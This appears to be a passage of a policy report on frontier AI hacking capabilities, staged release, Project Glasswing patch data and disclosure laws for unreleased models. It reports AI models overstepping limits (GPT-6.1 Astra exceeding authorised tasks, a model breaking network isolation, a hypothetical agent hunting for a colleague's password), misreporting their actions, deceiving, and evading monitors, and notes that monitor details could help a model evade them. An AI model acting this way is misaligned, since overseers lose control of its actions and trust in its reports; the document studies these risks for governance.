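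### How long an exclusive capability lasts

Rival companies can catch up much faster than open models do. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, two months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview and 16 days after Anthropic announced it. AISI found that both models were among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. OpenAI could hardly have trained a new model in 16 days, so it must already have been developing GPT-5.5 when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic's lead over its closest rival was probably a couple of months at most, though the two models weren't necessarily equal.

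An equivalent that anyone can download takes longer to appear. The earlier evidence on internal leads suggests that a company typically has a model for two to four months before the public gets something comparable, and open models follow four to seven months after that. The total is then six to eleven months from a company's first use of a new ability to the release of an open model that has it. If public tests overstate the abilities of open models as much as the LessWrong post suggests, the total could be about a year.

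These are averages, and a large jump may take longer to match. If open models had followed Mythos Preview's announcement by four to seven months, they would have matched it between August and November 2026. GLM-5.3 came out in August, but Epoch AI estimated that it was six to seven months behind closed models in hacking. This places it level with the closed models of January or February, before the jump.

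Several developments could make exclusive capabilities last longer. American companies are building data centres faster than their Chinese competitors, which have trouble getting chips, and Z.ai's Tang Jie has suggested that the gap between the two countries may be widening. Companies that use their best models to speed up their own research could pull further ahead, especially if they never release those models for others to distil. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, the public would wait longer for equivalent models, though the Chinese government might still have immediate access to them.

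An open release by one of the leaders, a stolen file or a much more efficient training method could almost eliminate the wait. Chinese companies could also get more computing power by renting or smuggling chips, and later by making better ones at home.

A good way to test the estimate is to see when an open-weight model first gets as far as Mythos Preview did on AISI's simulated network. If that happens by early 2027, about a year after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, even large jumps in ability spread at roughly the average rate. If it takes until 2028, companies can keep the most dangerous abilities to themselves for much longer than one would expect from their models' general test scores.

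## Whether delaying a release protects people or leaves them unprepared

An open-weight model typically matches a new ability of a company's model six to eleven months after the company's own staff start using that ability. Supporters of delay want software makers to spend those months repairing their products, before criminals have an equally good model. Critics argue that people adapt to AI by dealing with it, so if a company holds its models back for a year, the public has to cope with a year's progress at once, with little warning.

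### OpenAI's case for gradual release

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. It releases each model, watches how people use and misuse it, and applies the lessons to the next one. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden leap, so it treated weak models such as GPT-2 with great caution, as practice for AGI. The company now expects a series of gradually more useful systems and thinks releasing each one helps make the next one safer.

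Suppose AI learns to write convincing letters one year, imitate voices the next and hold live video calls the year after. A bank that faces these abilities one at a time can stop trusting letters first, then phone calls, then video. If all three arrive on the same day, the bank has to replace all its identity checks at once, while fraudsters are already at work.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, repeated the argument in *Our principles* (2026), writing that society has to contend with each level of ability in turn and that this takes time. In August 2026 he told a podcaster that "society and the model will evolve together", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* reported that he also said in that interview that fear of AI's risks can end up justifying a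 search for power. That is a reasonable warning about companies that keep models to themselves, though OpenAI has a financial interest in giving it because it earns its money by releasing models.

Altman describes the worry about GPT-2 as misplaced in hindsight, but OpenAI released the model in stages. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history, according to Fortune (2025). He thought its new account would make it more inclined to release models unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

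The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objects that some mistakes would leave nobody alive to learn from them. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of killing everyone, companies should wait to build it until they know how to prevent that. Gradual release also works less well when abilities improve in jumps. Mythos Preview was a jump in hacking ability, and releasing it promptly would have given the public the whole increase at once.

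The same safety page allows for exceptions, saying that if a model's risks become unacceptable, OpenAI may limit it to trusted users or release only tools that the model has developed. By September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, sounded more cautious. He wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the world was in a "narrow window" for securing critical systems with the best available models, and that OpenAI would unilaterally stop scaling up its models if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore now have similar policies on hacking, and both give selected defenders the full capability before the public.

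### A simple timing model

A small calculation makes the two claims easier to compare. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published model.

Suppose attackers match a capability P months after it is created. Defenders get access A months after its creation and then need D months to find and fix their weaknesses. Defenders are ahead if A + D is less than P, by a margin of P − A − D months. If the margin is negative, its size is the number of months they are exposed.

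Suppose D is 4, and attackers need 6 months to catch up if the company keeps the model away from them:

| What the company does | A | P | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives only defenders access, at once | 0 | 6 | 2 months to spare |
| Tells nobody for three months, then gives defenders access | 3 | 6 | 1 month of exposure |
| Tells nobody until attackers catch up | 6 | 6 | 4 months of exposure |
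| Releases the model to everyone at once, without effective safeguards | 0 | 0 | 4 months of exposure |

Complete secrecy leaves defenders exposed for as long as immediate open release does, but the exposure starts six months later. Withholding a model from the public helps defenders by lengthening P, but withholding it from defenders hurts them by lengthening A. Toner's proposal to use the time before a capability spreads depends on withholding the model from the public while giving defenders access.

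The calculation assumes that all defenders get access on the same day, work at the same speed, and can't start without the model. It also assumes that giving them access doesn't help attackers, but every new partner is another possible source of leaks, and the April intruders reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a contractor.

Nobody knows P in advance, either. If it is equally likely to be three months or nine, the average is still six, but a plan based on that average fails half the time. Defenders with immediate access would have five months to spare if P is nine months, but would be exposed for a month if it is three.

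The model fails where a fix is never installed, because D never ends. Suppose a manufacturer repairs a flaw in four months and 800 of the 1,000 hospitals that use its software install the fix. The other 200 remain vulnerable however early the manufacturer got access. They may be worse off than before, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the software to see what changed. Jim Reavis, who heads the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, warned that a published patch gives attackers a "complete blueprint", according to TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws*. WannaCry began spreading 59 days after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it exploited.

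### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began Project Glasswing, its restricted release of Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026 with about 50 partners. They included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on, so a repair at Microsoft also protects people outside the project.

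In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* (2026), the independent software developer Simon Willison agreed with the restriction. IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026) noted that some sceptics thought calling a model too dangerous to release was a marketing strategy.

In their first month, Anthropic and its partners used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Anthropic gave no total for how many of their flaws the partners had fixed.

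There are better figures for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Outside security firms checked many of the results before Anthropic reported them, while others went directly to the maintainers. Its public dashboard, which Anthropic (2026) last updated on 2 November, shows how slowly the repairs followed:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
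|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports with a patch | 6% | 12% |

The November figures cover several Claude models and all levels of severity. For high and critical flaws alone, maintainers had patched 75 of 530 by May, or 14%. Anthropic wrote that these flaws took two weeks to patch on average. If that average covers only patched flaws, it leaves out those that take longer to fix. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

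Maintainers produced 532 patches in a little over five months, or about 100 a month. At that rate, they would need almost four years to handle the remaining 4,458 reports. The backlog is probably less serious than that suggests, because some reports are mistaken, some repairs go unrecorded, and maintainers presumably fix the worst flaws first. Even so, a D of four months looks optimistic for volunteers. The dashboard also counts a flaw as patched once the maintainer releases a fix, even if few users have installed it.

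VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, provides the main outside check. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 442 Anthropic discoveries in the public catalogue of software flaws and found that attackers had exploited only two. It also reported that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service. They had confirmed six as low-severity flaws and not yet assessed the other nine.

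VulnCheck concludes that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The low number of exploited flaws fits that conclusion, but the number would also be low if maintainers had fixed the dangerous flaws in time. Anthropic hasn't yet named most of the flaws, so VulnCheck could not check whether attackers had used them.

VulnCheck also counted only 217 fixes, because it used Anthropic's ledger of individual findings instead of the dashboard. The ledger seems incomplete, since VulnCheck itself found twice as many catalogued flaws. VulnCheck took more than 1,600 duplicates in the ledger as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws first, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that Anthropic had listed twice.

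There is better evidence that other people could find some of these flaws. In June VulnCheck pointed out that several patches were older than Anthropic's reports. Another security firm, AISLE, had found a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. For flaws like these, attackers might not have needed a model as good as Mythos Preview, so the head start may have been much shorter than P suggests.

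### Defenders outside the first group

The first partners included few organisations from power, water or healthcare. On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, partly to fill those gaps, as Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes. In August it let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5. If repairs take four months from first access, the groups finish at very different times:

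| Defenders | First access in 2026 | Repairs finished |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 initial partners | 7 April | Early August |
| About 150 further organisations | From 2 June | From early October |
| Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plans, through a scanning tool | 21 August | Late December |

In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. If that is right, the initial partners had several months to spare, while some Enterprise customers may finish too late. The head start lasts until a developer releases a comparable model without guarding it well, since a well-guarded model doesn't help attackers. The forecast also means the main test of Glasswing may still be to come.

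The project creates extra work for organisations without access, which depend on their suppliers. The Cloud Security Alliance warned that the patches security teams needed to apply would probably overwhelm them. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools.

The scanning tool is one way to reach more of them. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that customers receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but cannot instruct the model themselves, for example to write an attack. This shortens A for defenders while giving attackers much less than direct access would. However, the tool scans only code the customer owns, so a hospital can't use it to check software it bought from someone else. Anthropic is also working with security companies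 to build Mythos 5 into products that hospitals and utilities already use.

### The limits on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public in September 2026 but restricted its hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classifies it as "Critical" in cybersecurity, the first model to reach that level. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. In one test it used two unknown flaws that weren't part of the test, and OpenAI began reporting them to the maintainers.

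At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. OpenAI planned to add more defenders later through its Daybreak Blue programme. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so it has a commercial reason to widen access despite the safety reason for limiting it.

Everyone else got a version trained to refuse forbidden requests for help with hacking. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who can try many methods may need only one that works, so OpenAI also uses separate filters and monitoring. The company admitted that these would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defense. A security team outside the programme may therefore have to wait even though the model is officially public.

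OpenAI described these limits before the release, so its account can't show how well they worked. It has also published much less than Anthropic about the flaws its testers found and fixed, which makes it harder to judge whether the testers used their head start well.

### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. The main worry this time was the model's own conduct. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes went beyond its authorised task in tests without checking with the user, and it did not always report accurately what it had done. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor.

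OpenAI had made the model more persistent, so it gave up less easily on difficult tasks. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains that the company had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. For example, suppose a user asks the model to tidy a shared folder, but it lacks permission to delete some of the files. A model that gives up easily will stop and ask, but a very persistent one may look for another employee's password.

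The timing model doesn't fit this case well, because the public has nothing to repair while it waits. The value of the delay depends on whether the developer can correct the model, and the delay can last as long as the developer is willing to lose sales. OpenAI also found the faults without a public release, which weakens the claim that companies have to release models to learn about them, though wider use might have revealed other faults.

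A delay protects the public only from harm that requires a release. TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that development should be safe whether a model is "in the company, or when we ship it to users". Mint reports that when another unreleased OpenAI model broke out of its network isolation on 20 September, monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours.

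Outsiders also have reason to want their own tests. OpenAI reported that the original GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. But Mint reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to make unauthorised attacks on software suppliers during a simulation. The tests measured different things, so both results may be correct. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also conceded that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. If a model can hide its faults from tests, a developer may end a delay too soon.

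By November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. The delay worked if the newer model stays within its authority both on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed and on new tests that OpenAI did not use in training.

### Dangers that nobody can patch

Cyberattacks differ from other dangers in that a defender can use the same model as the attacker to find a flaw, and one repair can protect millions of machines.

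**Biology.** Amodei pointed out that a defence against a virus made with a model's help could take years. Suppose D is 36 months and P is still 6. Immediate access leaves 30 months of exposure, and three months of secrecy raises that to 33. Early access helps a little, but to eliminate the exposure by withholding the model, companies would have to keep the ability from attackers for more than three years. Attackers also need materials and laboratory skills, which may give defenders more time than the model's release date suggests.

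But defenders can start work before the dangerous model exists. Altman proposes "pathogen-agnostic countermeasures", which protect people even when no one knows which disease is coming. If work on these starts two years before the capability exists, A is −24 and the exposure falls from 30 months to 6. In biology, an early, general warning may therefore be more useful than access to the model.

Suppose a model can persuade one person in twenty to transfer their savings to a stranger. Banks can delay large transfers, but no software update can make their customers harder to persuade. People may become more sceptical after hearing a few cloned voices, so the case for gradual release is more plausible for persuasion than for biology. But exposure to manipulation also does harm, and it is hard to tell when the public has adapted, because victims may never realise they were manipulated and so are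 hard to count.

Software companies generally benefit when other companies fix their flaws too, but an army wants its enemy's weaknesses to remain. If a model shows one country how to get past a neighbour's air defences, that country won't give the neighbour early access to the model. The neighbour may need years to build new equipment, and secrecy leaves it less time to do so. Delaying disclosure protects the first country's advantage but may put the neighbour's civilians in greater danger. Governments may also leave some software flaws unrepaired for their own use, as the NSA did with the flaw behind EternalBlue.

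### What would show that a delay worked

An evaluator would first need to know when the developer discovered the ability (P), when each group of defenders got access (A), and when attackers could first use an equivalent (D). Anthropic has published some of these dates for Mythos Preview. Installing fixes matters as much as releasing them. For programs that run on internet servers, researchers can often estimate how many servers have a fix installed by checking which version each one is running.

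Once an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview, researchers could use it to search old and current versions of the same programs for flaws. Suppose it finds 100 serious flaws in the April 2026 versions of the initial partners' software, and 80 of them are gone from the versions most customers run by then. If only 50 in 100 are gone from similar software whose makers did not have early access, that access may explain the difference.

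It may also be simply because the initial partners include some of the world's richest technology companies, which probably repair flaws faster anyway. A fairer comparison would measure how fast each organisation repaired flaws before and after it got access. The 150 organisations that joined from June would be especially useful, because they started at least eight weeks later than the first group. If their repairs sped up only after they joined, the model probably helped.

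Researchers would also have to study attacks, such as those on the two exploited flaws that VulnCheck identified, to find out whether attackers struck before a fix existed or after victims had failed to install it. An attack before the fix would mean that the head start was too short. If the attack came afterwards, a longer delay would have helped only victims who used it to update their systems.

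Anthropic has made part of the record checkable. For each flaw that it has reported or plans to report, the ledger lists a hash, a short code calculated from the full description. Even a small change to the description would produce a different hash. Once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone who saved the ledger can recalculate the hash and confirm that Anthropic knew about the flaw by a certain date, even though it kept the details secret until the maintainers had time to fix the flaw.

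## What companies must disclose about unreleased models

Anthropic publishes that ledger by choice. Three American states and the European Union require large developers to disclose some things about their models, but they require far less for a model that stays inside the company than for one that customers can use. The federal government has added only the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409.

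California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, reproduced in the legal archive AGORA). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amended version (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) in March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

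The three states use nearly the same definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, counting any later training. A large frontier developer has trained or started training such a model and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, because a model helped make a weapon, carried out an attack or theft without human oversight, or escaped control.

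The table compares what the largest developers have to do:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audit from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Developers | Revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | Any provider of a model with "systemic risk" |
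| Models | More than 10^26 training calculations | Same, if at least partly developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California | Normally more than 10^25 |
| Internal use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Report on internal use | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | Same | Same | How the developer has used the model, including to build or test other models |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency | The EU's AI Office |
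| Timing | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or a schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or a schedule the agency accepts | When the model goes on the market |
| Serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Can the public read the internal-use report? | No | No | No, but the developer publishes a redacted audit | A summary at most |
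| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All three states cut the incident deadline to 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

### What a developer can still keep quiet

SB 53 requires a large Californian developer to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it handles risks from using its models internally. The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks. But if it uses a model only internally, for example to write code for the next one, it doesn't have to tell the public that the model exists.

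A developer must publish a report on a particular model only when it "deploys" the model, which means letting a third party use it. A restricted release such as Project Glasswing counts as deployment because the partners use the model for their own work, but giving outsiders access mainly to test the model does not.

Even the confidential summaries may reveal little, because SB 53 doesn't specify what they must contain. A company could cover five models in two paragraphs without naming any of them. Journalists can't obtain the summaries through public-records requests, because all three states exempt them. New York's exemption cites section 1421 of the Act, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422, so a court may have to decide whether the exemption covers them.

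California originally considered stronger rules. An analysis by the California Legislature lists late amendments that took assessments of internal models out of public disclosure, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The thresholds also leave gaps. Safe Superintelligence sells nothing, so its revenue may stay below $500 million however capable its model becomes. It would have to report critical incidents once its model passed the computing threshold, but it would not have to file quarterly summaries. The computing threshold will also become outdated as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves threefold a year, as assumed earlier, a model that takes 10^26 calculations today could be matched next year with about 3.3 × 10^25, well below the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend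 updates to the definitions every year from 2027.

New York's law doesn't cover a model that a company builds and uses entirely in San Francisco. SB 53 largely doesn't cover secret work for the federal government, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity and the law doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

California's incident rules are narrow. A theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or a catastrophe, so a company that discovered a foreign state had copied its best model might not have to file an incident report with California. Loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. One other category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if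 nobody is harmed. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, so their developer would have had to report the break-in only if it fit that category, which is open to dispute.

The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The maximum European fine for the same company would be $600 million, so it matters whether European law applies to unreleased models.

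### Whether European law reaches a model nobody sells

The AI Act distinguishes between a model and a system, which is something people can use that contains a model, such as a coding assistant with access to files. "Placing on the market" means making a model or a system available for the first time, according to the definitions reproduced by Springlex (2024). "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use, including the supplier's own use. A company can therefore put a system into service without selling it to anyone, but the definition of "putting into service" does not include models.

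On the narrow reading, the Act does not cover a company that keeps its general-purpose model to itself, because Article 2(1)(a) applies to those who place such a model on the market. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes the Act's reach similarly.

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) sets out this reading but finds a wider one more persuasive, and Apollo Research also argues for the wider one. Both rely on Recital 97, an explanatory passage before the Act's articles, which says that a model should count as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Companies rarely use a bare model internally. They give it tools, permissions and access to their computers, which makes it part of a system.

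The company could reply that the same recital, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts a developer's own model used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But under the recital's next sentence, models with systemic risk, the kind at issue here, should always be subject to the relevant duties.

Suppose a company uses an unreleased model to produce training data for a chatbot it sells, and calls this an internal process. A regulator could answer that the data is essential to the chatbot, and that the model poses a systemic risk in any case. The company might then invoke the Act's exemption for research and development in Article 2(8). Apollo Research takes this exemption to cover only what happens before any deployment, internal or external. That seems right to me as a matter of ordinary language,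 because a company that uses one model to build another is researching the new model and has already put the old one to use.

 

The wider reading has two weaknesses. Recitals help courts interpret a law, but they can't create duties that its articles don't contain. The definition of putting a system into service also refers to own use "in the Union", so a developer that runs its unreleased model only in California could argue that European law doesn't apply to it even on the wider reading. Apollo Research concedes that some uncertainty remains.

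The Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook that developers can sign to show they comply with the Act, doesn't resolve this. The report it requires on a model's use is due when the model goes on the market, so European officials may not learn how a company used the model internally until that use has ended.

### What a useful report would contain

Charnock and colleagues propose questions that would fill the gap in all of these rules. The questions cover any model that a company uses for sensitive work on its own AI, such as research, training code, training data or safety tests, even if customers can also use it. A model with access to the training system can do the same damage there whether or not it is on sale.

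| Category | What the developer would report | What outsiders could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on a few public tests of AI research and programming; differences from public models; the share of internal computing that goes to these models | Whether abilities have jumped |
| Usage | Kinds of task; how long the model works without human direction; the share of changes to training code that an expert reviews | How far a mistake could spread |
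| Safeguards | Monitoring and logging; attempts to fool the monitors; results of tests for misalignment | Whether the company would notice a fault |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; how staff report incidents; how often the company revises its rules | Who could misuse the model |

If a company won't answer everything, one proposal is to start with four questions: which worrying behaviours it monitors for and how it would respond, how its internal models differ from its public ones, what safeguards the internal models have, and how much of the training code people review.

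The public would get a short version of the disclosure, and regulators or trusted evaluators would get the details. For example, a company might tell the public that its internal model is much better at hacking than anything it sells, and that people review most of the model's changes to training code. The confidential version might add that the model works alone for up to nine hours, that reviewers see 62% of the changes and that 340 employees have access. A water company would learn enough from the public version to ask for help with its security, but a rival would learn little.

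Charnock and colleagues want a new report every 90 days, or sooner if the company significantly changes how it uses its models. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed a different trigger in April 2026. According to Charnock and colleagues' summary, a developer would update its report whenever something invalidated its safety case, the structured argument that the model is safe enough to use. The length of the update would depend on how much the capability or risk had grown. If nothing important had changed, the quarterly report could mostly confirm the existing safety case.

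Suppose a company reports on 1 January that its model can't evade monitoring because it has no access to the monitoring software. On 10 February, engineers give it that access to fix a bug. Under a fixed quarterly schedule, the regulator would learn of the change around 1 April. The institute's proposal would require the company to report it at once, because its safety argument no longer holds.

Now suppose that on 1 March the company also starts using the model to write training data, and believes its safety case already covers this. The institute's trigger might not require a new report, but Charnock and colleagues would want one because the use is new and sensitive. Their rule is better at catching honest misjudgments, since the company must report the change even if it sees no danger. But it would produce more paperwork, and they admit that frequent reports could encourage companies to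 rush them.

### Checking what companies report

A report's value depends on the information the company puts into it. Hardly anyone can read these reports, so Charnock and colleagues are optimistic in thinking that companies have little incentive to mislead, since a written record could later expose them. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk but excuses those that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a regulator who has never seen the model will struggle to tell which false statements qualify.

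Illinois has the strongest check. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state to require annual independent audits. From 2028, an auditor with no financial interest in the company must get all reasonably necessary material, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The company can't make payment depend on the result, but it can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement. An earlier draft of New York's law included one, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE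 Act)* (2026).

The Illinois auditor checks whether the company followed the law and its own framework, not whether the model is safe. If the framework says that senior staff will "consider" the risks before using a model widely, a ten-minute meeting may be enough to comply.

Outside evaluators who work inside a company can examine the model itself, which gives them much better evidence than a document the company writes about itself. David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to get past part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. For a report published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Charnock and colleagues call this the first such assessment across companies.

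But the company decides whom to invite, for how long and what they may publish. Anthropic, for example, removed most of what METR had found most informative in its October assessment. The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary, so it imposes no fine on a company that ignores it.

Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* was a different kind of voluntary disclosure. It revealed that OpenAI had a better model than the ones it sold, which no state law required the company to do. In Charnock and colleagues' terms, it partly disclosed the model's capabilities. It didn't cover how long the model worked unsupervised or who could use it, and readers couldn't check the scores without the model and the test text.

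### Employees who speak up

Employees may know about a danger that the company has left out of its reports. SB 53 bars developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger or violation exists. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the employee who made the report monthly updates on the investigation.

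The main gap is the narrow definition of a covered employee, which means an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models but has no safety duties may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer when reporting a violation, but a company can create a serious danger without breaking any law. Contractors don't qualify either, although Anthropic's contractors had millions of exchanges with models whose bioweapon filters were off.

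An employee's protection also depends on whom they tell. California protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and certain colleagues who can investigate. The list leaves out journalists and the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' confidential summaries. Illinois copied most of these rules but added its emergency agency to the list. MultiState reports that New York dropped whistleblower protection from its final law.

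An employee who can't read the confidential summary can't know whether it is wrong. A state could easily fix this by requiring companies to show each summary to their safety staff before sending it.

### How well disclosure has worked so far

Most of the evidence on disclosure concerns public models and voluntary promises. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from researchers at Stanford and other institutions, scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their main models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the researchers added new questions and new companies, so the fall exaggerates how much any one company changed. The differences between companies are more informative. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, although IBM doesn't compete to build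 the strongest models.

Several companies have published safety reports late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 because it didn't consider it a frontier model. All three companies had signed international safety commitments in 2024. SB 53 now requires a report no later than deployment, so a company that publishes late risks a fine. An internal model has no launch date, so outsiders can't tell whether a report on it is late.

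An incident involving OpenAI and a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, shows how long a warning can take to reach a government. The portal was accessed on 18 June 2026. OpenAI knew about the access in August but did not report it to Australia until 10 September, 84 days after it happened. A 72-hour rule would have required a report by 3 September, even if OpenAI had learned of the access on the last day of August.

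The state deadlines probably wouldn't have helped, though. They apply only to critical safety incidents, which mostly require death, injury or enormous damage, and the reports go to American state officials. None of the three laws requires a developer to tell the organisation whose computers its model has entered.

### Objections to telling more

Companies have real secrets to protect. If a developer reveals that it has moved half its computing power to internal models, rivals may guess that a large training run has begun, or that AI is now doing much of the research, and speed up their own work. Charnock and colleagues suggest rounding or rescaling such figures, publishing some after a short delay and giving the rest only to regulators. This should work for most of their questions, because answers such as who reviews the code wouldn't help a rival build a better model.

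Details of safeguards are more sensitive. An attacker who knows exactly what a monitoring system looks for can avoid it, and a misaligned model might too. Charnock and colleagues therefore say that a company can usually publish the methods that shape a model's behaviour but should describe the systems that catch violations only in outline. The state laws let a company remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must describe and justify the cuts as far as it safely can and keep the full version for five years.

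A company may look less hard for faults if it has to publish whatever it finds. Confidential reporting reduces this temptation, which is a reason to keep some reports confidential even when they contain no trade secrets.

Companies can also object that the First Amendment limits the government's power to make them speak. American courts are more willing to accept required statements of fact than required opinions. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. Disclosure laws may therefore be easier to defend in court if they require countable facts, such as how many employees can use a model, rather than assessments of catastrophic risk, which call for judgment.

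Requirements to report countable facts are also harder to satisfy with empty phrases, but companies can still game them. A developer could truthfully report that people review 100% of the changes to its training code when one engineer approves 400 of them a day. Charnock and colleagues ask for the method of review along with the percentage, which guards against this kind of gaming and may be intended to. An auditor could also watch the engineer work.

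### How to test the rules

The simplest way to test the law is to use models that have since become public knowledge. California officials could reread the summary covering July 2026, when Anthropic finished Model 2, and check whether they could have learned from it that the model existed, that it was stronger than Mythos 5 and that staff were using it heavily. If not, the law failed on an easy case, whether or not Anthropic complied.

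While a model remains secret, an independent evaluator with full access could answer Charnock and colleagues' 15 questions about the company on the same day the company does. Comparing the two sets of answers would show what the company had left out.

Incidents need a different method, because nobody has a complete list. Suppose a company reports 12 incidents in a year, and inspectors working separately find 10, of which 6 are also on the company's list. The company reported 60% of the incidents the inspectors found. If it reported the same share of all incidents, there were about 20 in total (12 ÷ 0.6), and it left about 8 unreported. The true total is probably higher, because easily noticed incidents tend to end up on both lists.

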